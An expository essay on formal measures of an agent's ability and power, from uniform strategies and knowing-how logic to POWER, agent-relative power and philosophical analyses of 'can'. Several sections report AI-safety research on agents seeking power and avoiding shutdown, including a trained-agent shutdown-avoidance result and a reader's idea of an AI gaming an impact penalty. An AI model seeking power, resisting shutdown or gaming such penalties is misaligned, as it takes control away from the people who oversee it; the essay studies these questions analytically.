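Subjective ability does not require the agent to know everything about its situation. In an example from Jamroga and colleagues, a coercer tells a voter how to vote but cannot watch her do it. On her way out, she can show him proof of her vote or refuse. He can punish her unless she proves that she obeyed. This policy is uniform, and it ensures that she either votes as instructed or is punished, although he may never learn how she voted. The coercer has power over her because one policy works in all the cases he cannot distinguish, whereas the agent at the safe has no such policy.

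Requiring uniform strategies makes claims about ability harder to check. With perfect information, a program can check such a claim in time proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the length of the formula, but with imperfect information the problem is at least as hard as NP-complete problems, for which nobody has found an efficient general method. Jamroga and colleagues therefore compute upper and lower bounds. The upper bound assumes perfect information, because an agent that can't reach the goal when fully informed can't reach it with less information either.

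### One plan for every case

Wang (2015), in *A Logic of Knowing How*, treats "knows how" as a single two-place operator. Kh(ψ, φ) means that the agent knows how to achieve φ given ψ. It is true when there is one sequence of actions that the agent can always complete from every state where ψ holds, and that always ends in a state where φ holds. The idea comes from conformant planning, a branch of AI concerned with finding plans that are guaranteed to work despite uncertainty about the starting point.

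In Wang's first illustration, a person knows that they are at one of several marked places on a floor, but not which one. They still know how to reach safety, because moving right and then up works from every marked place, whereas moving right twice, or only up, fails from some. In his second illustration, a doctor has no such plan. A symptom has two possible causes, one treated with a and then b, the other with b and then a, and the wrong treatment may kill the patient. The doctor could cure the patient if told the cause, but no single sequence works for both.

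The safe poses the same problem as the doctor's case, but with 10,000 possible codes in place of the possible causes. Kh(closed, open) is false, but Kh(closed and the code is 7291, open) is true. The operator covers every state that meets the condition, including states the agent can rule out, so Kh(closed, open) stays false even after somebody tells the agent the code. To describe what an agent knows how to do on a particular occasion, Wang suggests a local version, which requires a condition ψ that the agent knows to hold and for which Kh(ψ, φ) is true. An agent that has learned the code meets this requirement.

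| Version | What it requires | Can the agent open the safe in one attempt? |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect information | A strategy that may vary with the code | Yes |
| Uniform strategy, objective | One code that is right for the actual safe | Yes |
| *De dicto* | Knowledge that some code is right | Yes |
| Uniform strategy, subjective or *de re* | One code that is right in every case the agent considers possible | No |
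| Wang's Kh(closed, open) | One sequence of actions that works from every closed state | No |

### What the measures give

To calculate POWER for the safe, suppose that it ends up either open or closed and stays that way forever. Each of these two states has a reward drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The agent can leave the safe alone or try to open it, and p is the chance that it succeeds if it tries. The larger of the two rewards averages 2/3 and the smaller averages 1/3.

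Half the time the agent prefers the safe closed. It then leaves it alone and receives the larger reward, 2/3 on average. The other half of the time it prefers the safe open and tries to open it, receiving the larger reward with probability p and the smaller with probability 1 − p. The expected value is therefore

1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × [p × 2/3 + (1 − p) × 1/3] = 1/2 + p/6

An agent that knows the code has p = 1 and a value of 0.667, while an agent that doesn't know it has p = 1/10,000 and a value of 0.50002, which is hardly better than having no choice.

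The standard definition of POWER gives 0.667 in both cases. The code is part of the state, and an optimal policy in a fully observed process can depend on every part of the state. Empowerment behaves similarly. If the modeller uses the true code, dialling 7291 leads to Open and dialling anything else leads to Jammed, so the agent's action can carry 1 bit into the later state. If the modeller uses the agent's beliefs, every code has the same 1/10,000 chance of opening the door, and the figure is 0 bits. (Counting the option of leaving the safe alone raises it to about 0.00005 bits.)

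The two results differ in the order of two operations. Let c be the code and x the action, and let P(open | x, c) be the chance that the door opens. Then

average over c of [max over x of P(open | x, c)] = 1

max over x of [average over c of P(open | x, c)] = 1/10,000

On the first line, the best action is chosen separately for each code, while on the second a single action has to serve for all of them. This is the difference between K ∃x and ∃x K, with an average replacing K and a maximum replacing ∃x. A modeller who tries to account for the agent's ignorance by calculating empowerment for each code the agent considers possible, then averaging the results, will wrongly get 1 bit, because each calculation already assumes that the agent knows the code.

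### More attempts

Suppose now that a wrong code does not jam the lock. The agent can dial 0000, then 0001, and so on until the door opens. This plan never depends on anything the agent doesn't know, and it works for every code, so the agent has the subjective ability to open the safe. With k attempts at k different codes, the chance of success is k/10,000. At ten seconds for each attempt, and ignoring the discount for delay, the figures are:

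| Attempts | Time | Chance of opening | Value, 1/2 + p/6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 seconds | 0.01% | 0.50002 |
| 100 | 17 minutes | 1% | 0.502 |
| 5,000 | 14 hours | 50% | 0.583 |
| 9,000 | 25 hours | 90% | 0.650 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 100% | 0.667 |

If reliable success means at least a 90% chance of succeeding, opening the safe is a feasible option if the agent has 25 hours to work undisturbed. A guard who passes every hour removes that option without touching the safe or telling the agent anything.

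The plan also requires memory. After a failed attempt the safe looks the same as before, so a uniform strategy that depends only on the present state keeps dialling the same code. *Uniform Strategies* (2012) notes that a player's ability to remember the game so far can be decisive when information is imperfect, whereas in many games with perfect information the current position is enough. A written list of failed codes could replace memory, as could a display showing the last code tried, since "dial the next number up" depends only on what the agent can see. An agent without memory or either of these aids could pick codes at random. It would almost certainly succeed eventually, but would have only a 63% chance of doing so within 10,000 attempts.

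On Wang's definition, whether the agent knows how to open the safe depends on what the lock does after the right code is entered. His plans are fixed sequences of actions, so they cannot include "stop when the door opens". Dialling all 10,000 codes in order counts as a plan for opening the safe only if the agent can keep dialling after the door opens and the later codes leave it open. Wang mentions plans with conditions and repetition as a natural extension, and *Uncertainty-Based Knowing How Logic* (Areces, Fervari and colleagues, 2023) describes later work in which plans can branch.

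### Calculating power from beliefs

Computing every measure from what the agent believes, instead of from the true state of the world, gives the right answer for the safe with one attempt, but it can give the wrong answer when those beliefs are false. An agent that is wrongly certain the code is 1234 would get a value of 0.667, even though entering that code would jam the lock.

It would be better to use the agent's beliefs to determine its action and the facts to determine the outcome. With a single safe, though, the result depends on luck. An agent that happens to guess the correct code, 7291, gets the same score as one that has seen it, much as it would under objective ability. To distinguish them, the modeller has to consider all 10,000 codes the safe might have had. An agent that has seen the code succeeds every time, giving it a value of 0.667. The guesser and an agent that always dials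 1234 succeed once in 10,000, so each has a value of 0.50002.

The value then depends on which safes are chosen. If a tenth of owners leave the lock on its factory code, an agent that always dials that code has p = 0.1 or slightly more and a value of about 0.517. It has this advantage whether it learned that some owners keep the factory code or acquired the habit by accident.

Beliefs also change while an agent acts. Moore imagines that the person at the safe has the combination on a piece of paper. She doesn't know it yet, but she can open the safe by reading the paper and dialling what it says. Moore's definition of "can" for a sequence of actions allows for this, because it requires the agent to know what to do first and to know that at each later step it will know what to do next. A measure that fixed the agent's whole plan from its present beliefs would give her 0.50002, while letting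 the plan respond to what she reads would give her 0.667.

Werner (2025), in *Conceptual Logical Foundations of Artificial Social Intelligence*, illustrates the general effect with a guest who wakes in a dark hotel room and finds the light switch. Information reduces the number of situations the guest might be in but increases the number of strategies available. With the safe, an agent that dials without information has 10,000 strategies. An agent that will see the code first can assign any of 10,000 actions to each of 10,000 situations, which gives it 10,000^10,000, or 10^40,000, strategies. Only one of these opens the safe whatever the code is, so the rise in value from 0.50002 to 0.667 is a better measure of what the paper is worth than the number of strategies.

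### A code the agent could only calculate

Now suppose the agent again has one attempt, but a 617-digit number is written on the door. The agent knows that this number is the product of two primes and that the code is four particular digits from the middle of the smaller prime. If the owner chose the primes well, no publicly known method could find the primes in a practical amount of time. The agent's chance of dialling the correct code is therefore still about 1 in 10,000, even though the number on the door fully determines it.

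The agent can now open the safe on every version in the table. Arithmetic is the same in all possible situations, so only one code fits the number on the door, which rules out the other 9,999 closed states. "Dial 7291" now succeeds from every state the agent considers possible. As Jamroga and colleagues point out, subjective and objective ability coincide for a goal of this kind when the agent cannot confuse its actual state with any other. If the condition in Wang's operator includes the number on the door, one plan works in every state that meets the condition, so the agent knows how to open the safe.

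This is a form of logical omniscience, the assumption that agents know everything that follows from what they know. Logics of knowledge that use possible situations normally imply it, because whatever follows from the agent's knowledge is true in every situation where that knowledge is true. Wang says his logic may give rise to "a new kind of logical omniscience", in which an agent knows how to reach a goal whenever its abilities in fact provide a good plan for it. His models include what the agent knows about each action and its effects, so someone who knew what every door in an enormous maze led to would count as knowing the way out, even if working out the route would take a lifetime.

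Moore had noticed the problem in his own system. The laws of arithmetic imply that every positive whole number is the sum of four squares, but we shouldn't assume that a person who knows those laws knows this. He adds that modelling knowledge with possible situations makes it hard to describe exactly where someone's reasoning stops. Suppose John knows P, that P implies Q, and that Q implies R, but tends to miss the last step. R is true in every situation compatible with what John knows. The formalism has nothing that corresponds to the step he missed, so we can represent his mistake only by denying, at the end, that he knows what is true in all those situations.

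He also credits John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, with a distinction that applies to the safe. A person may be able to check whether a number solves a complicated equation without being able to produce a solution. The agent at the safe could test a proposed prime factor with a single division but cannot find one. Neither modal logic nor possible situations distinguish these two abilities.

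Calculating power from beliefs helps only if the modeller uses the actual agent's beliefs rather than an ideal reasoner's. The standard rules of probability require certainty about anything that follows from what one is certain of, so an ideal reasoner would assign probability 1 to 7291, and its value would be 0.667. The actual agent still considers thousands of codes possible, although arithmetic excludes all but one, so its value is 0.50002.

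Werner comes closer by distinguishing objective from subjective ability in a different way. In his usage, an agent objectively can do something if a suitable strategy exists, and subjectively can do it if that strategy is in its repertoire, which is limited by its know-how and capacities. He imagines an average chess player who logically has a winning strategy but could not produce it, while the player's grandmaster opponent sees it. Both players see the whole board, so uniform strategies would not distinguish them. The safe is harder for this approach, because dialling 7291 is well within the agent's repertoire. Werner grants that an agent may have a plan for some result without realising it, and that his definition does not separate this case from one where the agent does realise it.

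Areces and colleagues address this by adding a relation that links plans the agent cannot tell apart. An agent may have a good plan available and still not know how to reach its goal, because it cannot distinguish the good plan from bad ones. They also allow for actions that the agent is unaware of and so never considers. If the relation links all 10,000 ways of dialling, the agent does not know how to open the safe, even when the number on the door determines the code. But the logic takes the relation as given rather than deriving it from the agent's computing power, so the modeller must already know that the agent cannot do the calculation in time.

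Moore suggests modelling the steps of the reasoning instead. John might use the rule that P implies Q only when he is trying to prove Q, and the rule that Q implies R only once Q has come up. If he starts with P and wants to know whether R is true, neither rule applies, so he does not reach R. Moore finds this promising for many purposes, though it breaks down for reasoning about what one person knows about another's knowledge. A measure of power could similarly run the agent's own procedure on many doors with different numbers and record how often it dials the right code. An agent that can only guess would succeed on about one door in 10,000, while one that had found a fast way to factor the numbers would succeed every time.

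## A prisoner before a firing squad: plans the agent would never find

A dozen soldiers are about to shoot a prisoner. Alex Turner, who posts on the forum LessWrong as TurnTrout, used this case in a short talk in June 2020 to show a flaw in average optimal value, the quantity behind POWER. He said that human brains are not secure systems, so some strange series of twitches by the prisoner would probably incapacitate every soldier who saw it. An optimal policy for almost any goal would start with those twitches and then pursue the goal. The prisoner's average optimal value is therefore still high, even though he is about to die.

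Some readers of the transcript doubted that such twitches exist. One reader defended the idea by pointing to epilepsy. Another could imagine it if someone could do something like backpropagation through a human mind, calculating how a small change in each movement would alter the soldiers' response. The argument doesn't require such twitches, because it works for any course of action that would save the prisoner but that he would never think of, such as saying exactly the right words to the officer in charge.

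Turner counts the high score as a defect because people would say the prisoner has very little power. He argues that if the measure is right and they are wrong, then what people have in mind when they feel powerful must be wholly subjective, so he prefers to change the measure.

### Power relative to a planner

His remedy is to stop asking how well someone in the prisoner's position could achieve various goals and to ask how well the prisoner himself could. Let A be the agent's planning algorithm. It takes a history h, which is everything the agent has observed so far, and a goal R, and it returns a policy A(h, R). If V_R(s, γ | π) is the value of state s under policy π, the two measures are

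POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

POWER_A(h, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V_R(s, γ | A(h, R)) − R(s)]

where s is the agent's current state and E is again the average over goals. The second line is agent-relative power. Subtracting it from the first gives

(1 − γ)/γ × E[V*_R(s, γ) − V_R(s, γ | A(h, R))]

which is never negative, because no policy does better than an optimal one. This difference is the value the agent loses, on average, by planning imperfectly.

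Turner also thinks the remedy explains how anyone can have power in a universe where each person will take only one course of action. The prisoner will do one thing, but we can still work out what his algorithm would return for other goals.

Turner and colleagues give essentially the same definition in an appendix, with a function that takes a goal and a discount and returns, informally, the best policy the agent knows about. They illustrate it with an agent that has an enormous number of actions, ten to the power of ten billion. From the start, half of these lead left and half lead right. On the left, half the actions lead to one final state and half to another. On the right, one action leads to a third final state, one leads to a fourth, and all the rest lead to a fifth. If the rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1 and the agent is very patient, three different planners get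 these scores:

| Planner | At the start | On the left | On the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Knows everything except the two rare actions | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Optimal | 5/6 | 2/3 | 3/4 |

The planner in the middle row can reach only one final state from the right, so it has more power on the left, but POWER, in the bottom row, is higher on the right. If this planner learned the two rare actions, its score on the right would rise from 1/2 to 3/4 without any change in the environment.

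### A million sequences

That planner lacks information, since it has never seen what the rare actions do. Suppose instead that the prisoner lacks only time to think. He can blink his left or right eye at each of 20 moments, which gives 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible sequences. Exactly one of them disables the soldiers. He knows enough about the soldiers to work out without error whether any given sequence would succeed, but he has time to check only 1,000, which he picks at random. His chance of finding the right one is 1,000/1,048,576, or about 0.001.

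To calculate his power, suppose there are ten final states, one in which the soldiers have shot him and nine that he can choose between if he escapes. With uniform rewards and a patient agent, his POWER is 10/11, or 0.909. It would be the same if the soldiers went home and left him a gun. His agent-relative power is

1/2 + 0.001 × (10/11 − 1/2) = 0.5004

which is barely above the 0.5 he would score if they had already fired.

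With no number on the door, the agent at the safe could think for a year and be no closer to the code. The prisoner, by contrast, only needs more time. If he checks 1,000 sequences a second, he has a 90% chance of finding the right one within 16 minutes. Reaching the same chance takes 11 days with 30 movements and 31 years with 40. His POWER is 0.909 in all three cases.

We can separate the two problems by imagining an ideal reasoner who has seen only what the agent has seen but plans perfectly. Averaged over the situations the agent might be in, the gap in performance between the optimal policy and the ideal reasoner is the loss from missing information, and the gap between the ideal reasoner and the agent is the loss from limited search. The whole loss comes from missing information in the case of the safe with no number on the door, and from limited search in the case of this prisoner.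 A real prisoner would have both problems, since he doesn't know how the soldiers' brains work and couldn't do the calculation if he did.

A rare plan can still be easy to find. Suppose the prisoner could check, after each movement, whether his sequence was still on the right track. He could try a left blink at each moment and switch to the right eye whenever the check failed, so 20 checks would be enough. Only one sequence in a million would still succeed. A measure that counted the proportion of successful policies would therefore give the same score to a prisoner who can check, and certainly escapes, as to one who can't, and almost certainly dies.

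Search is limited by more than time. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes AI agents in terms of bounded rationality, the economist Herbert Simon's idea that real decision-makers have limited information, computation and time, so they look for a solution that is good enough. It treats managing these limits as part of what an agent computes. A real prisoner would spend his last seconds thinking about running, pleading or bribery. He would never consider blinking in code, so his chance of finding the sequence would be zero however fast he thought. The algorithm A must therefore include how the agent decides which plans to consider and when to stop looking.

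### Agents without a place for a goal

In the discussion after the talk, Daniel Filan questioned whether agents have the form A(h, R). A learning algorithm takes a history and a goal, given as rewards, and produces a policy. But a deployed Atari player is usually the policy that such an algorithm produced. It turns what it sees into moves and has no obvious input for a new goal. Filan allowed that its neural network might contain a goal that someone could change by altering some bits.

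Turner agreed that this would be a worry for anyone applying the measure to an actual system, but he defended the measure as a conceptual tool. He said that people may not divide neatly into a goal and a planner either, but treating them as if they did helps explain what they mean by power.

For the Atari player, the score depends on what we take A to be. If A is the finished network, changing R doesn't change its moves, and with uniform rewards it scores 1/2, like the robot that only presses red. If A is the training procedure, the score may be much higher, but it measures what the developers could get by training the system again. That score may be the right one for judging the developers' power, but it would be a mistake to credit it to the network.

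Some systems take a goal as an input, and the objection has less force for them. *General agents contain world models* (2025) defines a bounded agent as a policy that depends on the history and a goal, with a maximum goal depth and a failure rate δ. The maximum goal depth is roughly how many sub-goals the agent can string together. The failure rate limits how far the agent may fall short of an optimal one. With δ = 0.1, for example, it must succeed at least 90% as often. This limit applies to every goal up to the maximum depth, so a single plan that the agent can't find is enough to violate the limit. Disabling the soldiers is one goal with no obvious sub-goals, but the prisoner would need a δ of at least 0.999 to include it, even if he were excellent at everything else. The definition is therefore useful as a guarantee, but less useful as a measure of how much an agent can do overall.

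### Deciding what an agent can find

Ben Pace, another participant, thought that the notion of an attainable policy "was doing a lot of work". He did not know how to define which solutions a human or a given AI could find. He expected some AI eventually to cross a threshold beyond which it could start taking much more control of the world, but he did not know how to tell when such options become attainable.

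Turner suggested imagining an algorithm about as intelligent as a human, by some formal score or a more ordinary standard, and giving it many different goals. When Pace asked where this algorithm would come from, Turner proposed limiting how much history it is given and how long it can search. He said he did not yet have clean answers.

A general intelligence score seems too coarse, because two planners with the same score could find different plans, as an architect and a surgeon do. The two limits are more useful because experimenters can vary them. In the blinking example, the prisoner's chance is 0.1% with 1,000 checks and 95% with a million. A figure calculated only for the smaller budget would not show this increase. For systems that researchers can run repeatedly, reporting agent-relative power at several budgets would at least show where Pace's threshold might lie.

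Another difficulty arises if an agent applies the measure to itself. One reader suggested penalising an AI for actions that change how well it expects it would achieve other goals, but noted that this leads to paradoxes of self-reference. To predict what it would do later, the agent has to predict its own planning, which takes the penalty into account. If the agent expected a first step towards a button granting omnipotence to lead to more steps, it would penalise that first step heavily. But the reader saw a loophole. If the first step also served the agent's ordinary task, the agent might expect the penalty to keep it from taking more steps, and so would penalise the first one less.

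### Choosing the goals

Habryka, a third questioner, objected to averaging over goals, which requires a probability distribution over them. He thought that power might appear only for very particular distributions. If we drew only from strange goals that favour being unable to act, the agent would want to shut itself off.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge in their paper that POWER is sensitive to this choice. In the door example, if every goal gives a reward of 1 for being in Off and 0 for any other state, the POWER of Off is 1 and no state has more. Turner's answer in the talk was to use a neutral distribution, such as one that spreads probability as evenly as possible or draws each state's reward independently. He added that his theorems cover only finite processes, because it is unclear what an even distribution over infinitely many utility functions would be.

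The theorems also have a stronger defence, described earlier: they hold for most ways of shuffling the rewards between states. This defence does not apply to agent-relative power. In the example with five final states, the right-hand side contains a copy of the left-hand side's two options plus a third, so its POWER is at least as high for most shuffles. For the planner that doesn't know the rare actions, the ranking is reversed, and shuffling the rewards doesn't change which states it knows how to reach.

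The choice of goals therefore matters more when the planner is imperfect. A chess grandmaster is far better than a beginner at winning, but might be hardly better at steering a game towards an arbitrary arrangement of pieces. Averaging over all possible arrangements would hide most of the skill she shows when pursuing the goals that chess players actually have. An average over those actual goals seems more relevant to how much power people have, though someone has to decide which goals to include.

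*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defines power without averaging over a distribution of goals. In the simplest version of the definition, one choice gives an agent more power than another if it makes available every lottery that the other does and at least one more, where a lottery is an assignment of probabilities to outcomes. This leaves many choices unranked. If one door leads only to a library, and another leads to a kitchen or a garden, neither gives more power. The definition also doesn't solve Turner's original problem, because a decision tree that contains every possible movement also contains the twitches.

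### Seeking power without planning well

Later research relaxes the assumption of optimal planning, but only in its account of what agents choose. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) covers any decision procedure with an adjustable setting, such as a reward function. The procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if every setting that makes it favour the first set can be rearranged to make it favour the second.

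In their example, the video game Pac-Man, going left leads to a ghost and immediate death, while going right leads to a cherry or an apple. Suppose a utility function gives death 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0. Swapping the value of death with that of either fruit produces a function that favours staying alive. Every function that favours death allows two such swaps, so at least twice as many rearrangements favour fruit as favour death. In general, if there are n suitable rearrangements that do not overlap, at least n times as many settings favour the larger set of outcomes. A decision procedure can satisfy the condition without being optimal. One that picks among the three outcomes at random does, because it is always more likely to end up with fruit, but one that always chooses death does not.

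They still, however, define a policy as power-seeking if it leads to states with high average optimal value. By that definition the random procedure tends to seek power, because two times in three it goes right, towards a pair of outcomes with a POWER of 2/3 under uniform rewards. But it picks between the cherry and the apple without regard to its goal, so it has no ability to use that power, and its agent-relative power is 1/2 on either side.

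Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, change which goals the agent might have. They assume that training gives the agent a goal drawn at random from those for which its training behaviour was optimal. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the agent may have learned to reach either the coin or the end of the level. They then put a trained agent in a new situation where it can shut down or continue. The agent never visited the shutdown state or the other new states in training, so its training behaviour remains optimal if the reward for shutdown is swapped with the reward for another new state.

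If a patient enough agent can return to n states often enough, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals lead it to avoid shutdown, or 90% when n is nine. The proof also assumes that rewards are never negative and that the agent cannot return from the new situation to any state it saw in training. It introduces no new measure of power. It still assumes that the agent acts optimally for whatever goal it has learned, so a prisoner with a goal that favors survival would begin with the twitches.

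### People who make mistakes

The measure on which Ruiz-Serra and colleagues build puts the agent's limits into the definition itself. It comes from Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. They want AI systems to protect and increase the power of people. For each person, they define

W = log2 of the sum over goals g of V(g)^ζ

where a goal is an event the person might want, V(g) is the probability that it happens when the person pursues it, and ζ is a number above 1 that favours reliable outcomes. Someone who can achieve any of k goals for certain has log2 k bits of power. With ζ = 2, a choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit, while four goals that each succeed half the time are worth 0 bits.

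If each of the prisoner's ten final states is a goal, a perfect planner would score 3.3 bits on this measure. A prisoner who can check 1,000 sequences is certain to succeed if his goal is to be shot, but has about a 0.001 chance of achieving each of the other nine, so he scores about 0.00001 bits. An AI that maximised this measure would therefore have a reason to tell him the sequence, whereas one that maximised his POWER would not, because POWER assumes he follows the optimal policy, which already includes the sequence.

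In the model behind V(g), the person follows habit with some probability. Otherwise, they choose each action with probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is how good they think the action is for their goal and β measures how rational they are. If β is 0, they choose at random, and as β grows, they more consistently choose the action they think is best.

This model describes someone who makes mistakes in choosing, not someone who cannot find a plan. At β = 5, the prisoner chooses correctly 99.3% of the time between certain success and certain failure. If he follows no habits and we ignore discounting, the model gives him about an 82% chance of producing all 20 blinks correctly, while the planner with 1,000 checks has a 0.1% chance. The first figure is so much higher because the model calculates the value of every movement before it adds any mistakes, so the prisoner doesn't have to search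 for the plan.

Heitzig and Potham allow β to vary with the situation, and they chose the model mainly to give the AI good incentives. Setting β to 0 in the firing squad case would reduce the prisoner's chance to about one in a million. But whoever sets it that low must already know that the plan is hard to find.

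## A person who cannot bring herself to take red candy: ability and trying

Agent-relative power and Heitzig and Potham's measure both start by supposing that the agent has a certain goal, and then work out how well it would do. Neither includes any check on whether the agent could come to pursue that goal. The same gap appears in the best-known philosophical account of ability, the conditional analysis:

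S has the ability to A if and only if S would A if S tried to A.

David Hume gave a version of it in 1748, in a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He wrote that liberty can only mean a power to act or not act as the will determines, and that everyone who is not a prisoner in chains has it. In 1912 G. E. Moore, a Cambridge philosopher (not the Moore who wrote about the safe), proposed a version with "chose" in place of "tried". It appealed to philosophers who thought that people can be free even if earlier causes determine everything they do. Such causes may have ensured that a man stayed in his chair, but it can still be true that he would have stood up if he had chosen to, and on this analysis that means he was able to stand.

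Later writers mostly settled on "tried". Kittle (2023) explains in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals* that people do some things without first choosing to, and that a deliberate choice can spoil a highly skilled performance. These writers usually understood trying as doing whatever one thinks an action requires in order to perform it, rather than as a separate mental event that comes before the action. On this view, a person who opens a door in the normal way has also tried to open it.

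The analysis is right about most cases. If she tried, an ordinary adult would cross the room but would not jump thirty metres, and she can do only the first. The analysis also explains why Sylvia can walk out of her lecture although she almost certainly won't. Anyone who rejects it therefore has to explain why it is right so often.

The objections depend on how we read "would". On a theory that Robert Stalnaker published in 1968, "if p were true, q would be" is true in a world w if q is true in the world most like w in which p is true. Call that world f(p, w). The conditional analysis then becomes

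S can A in w if and only if S does A in f(S tries to A, w).

### The bowl of candy

In 1968 the philosopher Keith Lehrer described someone in front of a bowl of small red sugar balls who has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they look like drops of blood. Kearl and Wallace call her Mary in *Agentive Modals and Agentive Modality*. Nothing is wrong with Mary's arm, and she would take a candy if she chose to, but she cannot choose to.

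To apply the conditional analysis, we look at the world most like ours in which Mary tries to take a candy. Her phobia stops her from trying, so in that world she doesn't have it, and she takes the candy easily. The analysis therefore implies that she can take one in the actual world. *Dispositional accounts of abilities* (Vetter and Jaster, 2017) discusses a starker case from Peter van Inwagen, in which Betty is in a coma. If she tried to raise her arm, she would be conscious and would succeed, so the analysis implies that she can raise it now.

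A defender could reply that Mary might well fail if she tried, because of her phobia. Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016), in *Agentive Modals*, have some sympathy with this reply, but it is harder to say that Betty might well fail if she tried. A defender could also reply that Mary has the ability physically and lacks it only psychologically. That may be so, but ordinary claims about what people can do seem to cover both kinds of ability.

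Trying can also make someone fail. In an example from Mandelkern and colleagues, a healthy man can breathe normally for the next five minutes, but if he tried to, he would concentrate on his breathing and breathe abnormally. Like Austin's golfer, who tried and missed, he seems to have the ability even though the conditional "if he tried, he would succeed" is false.

### Two repairs

Donald Davidson thought the problem was the verb. Trying and choosing are themselves things a person may be unable to do, so the question of ability comes up again. In 1973 he proposed using only verbs for which it makes no sense to ask whether someone can do them. On his version, a person can do something intentionally if she does it whenever she has desires and beliefs that make it rational.

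The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies Davidson's test to Lehrer's case. If Mary wanted red candy and believed that reaching into the bowl was a way to get some, she would reach in, so she passes this test as she passed the old one. But her phobia keeps her from having that desire, just as it kept her from trying, so changing the verb doesn't solve the problem.

Roderick Chisholm added a condition instead. In his 1967 account, something is in a person's power if she could bring it about by undertaking some action, and nothing already guarantees that she won't undertake it. This excludes Mary if her phobia guarantees that she won't reach for the candy. Kittle thinks the condition is too weak. He imagines Kasumi, who has entered a prize draw. She has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting a phone call at 1:05 to say she has won a car, and she would then only have to confirm her details. Nobody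 phones. If she had tried to confirm her details at 1:06, she would have secured the car, and before 1:05 nothing guaranteed that she wouldn't try. On Chisholm's account, securing the car was therefore in her power, even though she didn't know she had entered the draw and had no influence over the call.

### Some action that is available

Mandelkern and colleagues keep the conditional but change what goes into it. What the person tries need not be the thing she is able to do, and it has to be "practically available" to her. Let Av be the set of actions practically available to S. On their act conditional analysis,

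S can A in w if and only if, for some B in Av, S does A in f(S tries to B, w);

S cannot avoid doing A in w if and only if, for every B in Av, S does A in f(S tries to B, w).

The second line corrects a mistake in the older analysis. Suppose John is in a lift with two buttons, and someone has crossed the wires so that the ground-floor button takes him to the basement and vice versa. On the older analysis, he cannot avoid a floor if he would end up there even when he tried not to. If he tried to avoid the ground floor, he would press the basement button and end up on the ground floor, so he cannot avoid it. By the same reasoning, he cannot avoid the basement, yet he can't be bound to end up on both floors. On the act conditional analysis, he can avoid either floor, because both buttons are available to him and they lead to different places.

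The new analysis gives the right answer about Mary as long as taking a candy is not practically available to her. Mandelkern and colleagues suggest that an action is usually practically available to someone if she could reasonably decide on it as a way of doing, or not doing, the thing in question. This normally requires her to know that the action is a way of doing or not doing that thing.

They illustrate the requirement with a grid of a hundred buttons, one of which wins a prize. Lizzie may press one button and, like the agent at the safe, doesn't know which one wins. Suppose it is button 7. Whether pressing it is in Av depends on the question. It is not in Av when the question is whether Lizzie can win, because she doesn't know it is a way to win, but it is in Av when the question is whether she can press button 7, because she knows how to do that.

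As with the safe, there is also an objective reading, which relies on a full description of Lizzie's situation. On that reading she can win by pressing 7. The objective reading is still stricter than physical possibility. Suppose an expert darts player and the hopeless Susie are both throwing darts that are heavier than they realise. On the objective reading, the expert can hit the bull's-eye, because he only has to allow for the weight. It is not clear that Susie can, because she would be no more likely to hit it if she knew about the weight.

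What it is reasonable to do depends on more than what a person knows. A man who turns down dinner by saying "I'm not able to come, I'm going to a film" may be speaking truly, since he has decided against dinner and people should generally stick to their decisions. If his friend replies that he can come by skipping the film, she may be speaking truly too, because her reply makes dinner an available action again. Mandelkern and colleagues exclude taking the candy on similar grounds, since it would not be reasonable for someone with that phobia to decide to take one. This flexibility suits conversation, but a measure of power that copied it would lower an agent's score every time the agent made a decision.

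### Whether she can try

A person who does not know she has a phobia might think the matter over, reasonably conclude that she would like a candy, and then find that she cannot reach for one. Kittle points out that taking a candy now seems practically available to her. Since she would succeed if she tried, the act conditional analysis implies that she can take one. Kearl and Wallace describe almost the same case, in which a well-meaning therapist has misled the patient about her condition. They accept that the objective reading avoids the problem, because a full description of her situation includes the phobia.

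Kittle thinks that no definition of availability will save the analysis. If trying to do something is simply acting, as most of the analysis's defenders assume, then asking whether Mary can try is already asking about an ability, which is what the analysis was supposed to explain. Cases like Mary's will again be counterexamples if the definition is wrong about whether she can try, and if it is right, it is already an account of what she can do and the conditional is unnecessary. An analysis that uses "choose" is less vulnerable to this objection, because choosing is one particular kind of act and could have a separate account.

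Kearl and Wallace make a related objection about basic actions, which a person performs without doing anything else, such as raising an arm. Suppose a skilled golfer misses a shot because of a gust of wind. On the objective reading, he could have made it, because aiming to the right of a certain tree would have worked and he had that option. But he had that option only because he could try to aim there, and the analysis doesn't explain that ability. It explains complicated abilities in terms of simple ones, which it leaves unexplained. Kearl and Wallace add that every attempt so far to reduce ability to conditionals has run into this kind of trouble, so the next one probably will too.

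Mandelkern and colleagues admit the circularity. They say they want to clarify what ability claims mean, not to reduce ability to something else, and the circularity may not matter much for that purpose. It matters more to someone building a measure, because a computer cannot calculate a score from the set of available actions until someone has specified that set.

### Finks and masks

Michael Smith, Kadri Vihvelin and Michael Fara have defended a different way of saving Hume's idea. They point out that simple conditionals also fail for the dispositions of ordinary objects. For example, "it would break if struck" doesn't capture what it is for a glass to be fragile. A glass that would turn to steel just before the blow is fragile now, although it wouldn't break. Philosophers call whatever would remove the disposition a fink. A glass packed in styrofoam is also fragile, but the packing, which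 they call a mask, prevents it from breaking.

A reverse fink would supply a missing disposition. For example, a dead wire might have a device that would switch on the current as soon as anyone touched it. The wire has no disposition to conduct now, although it would conduct if touched. Vetter treats Lehrer's case as a reverse fink in *Are Abilities Dispositions?*. Mary lacks the ability to take a candy, but she would gain it together with the ability to try.

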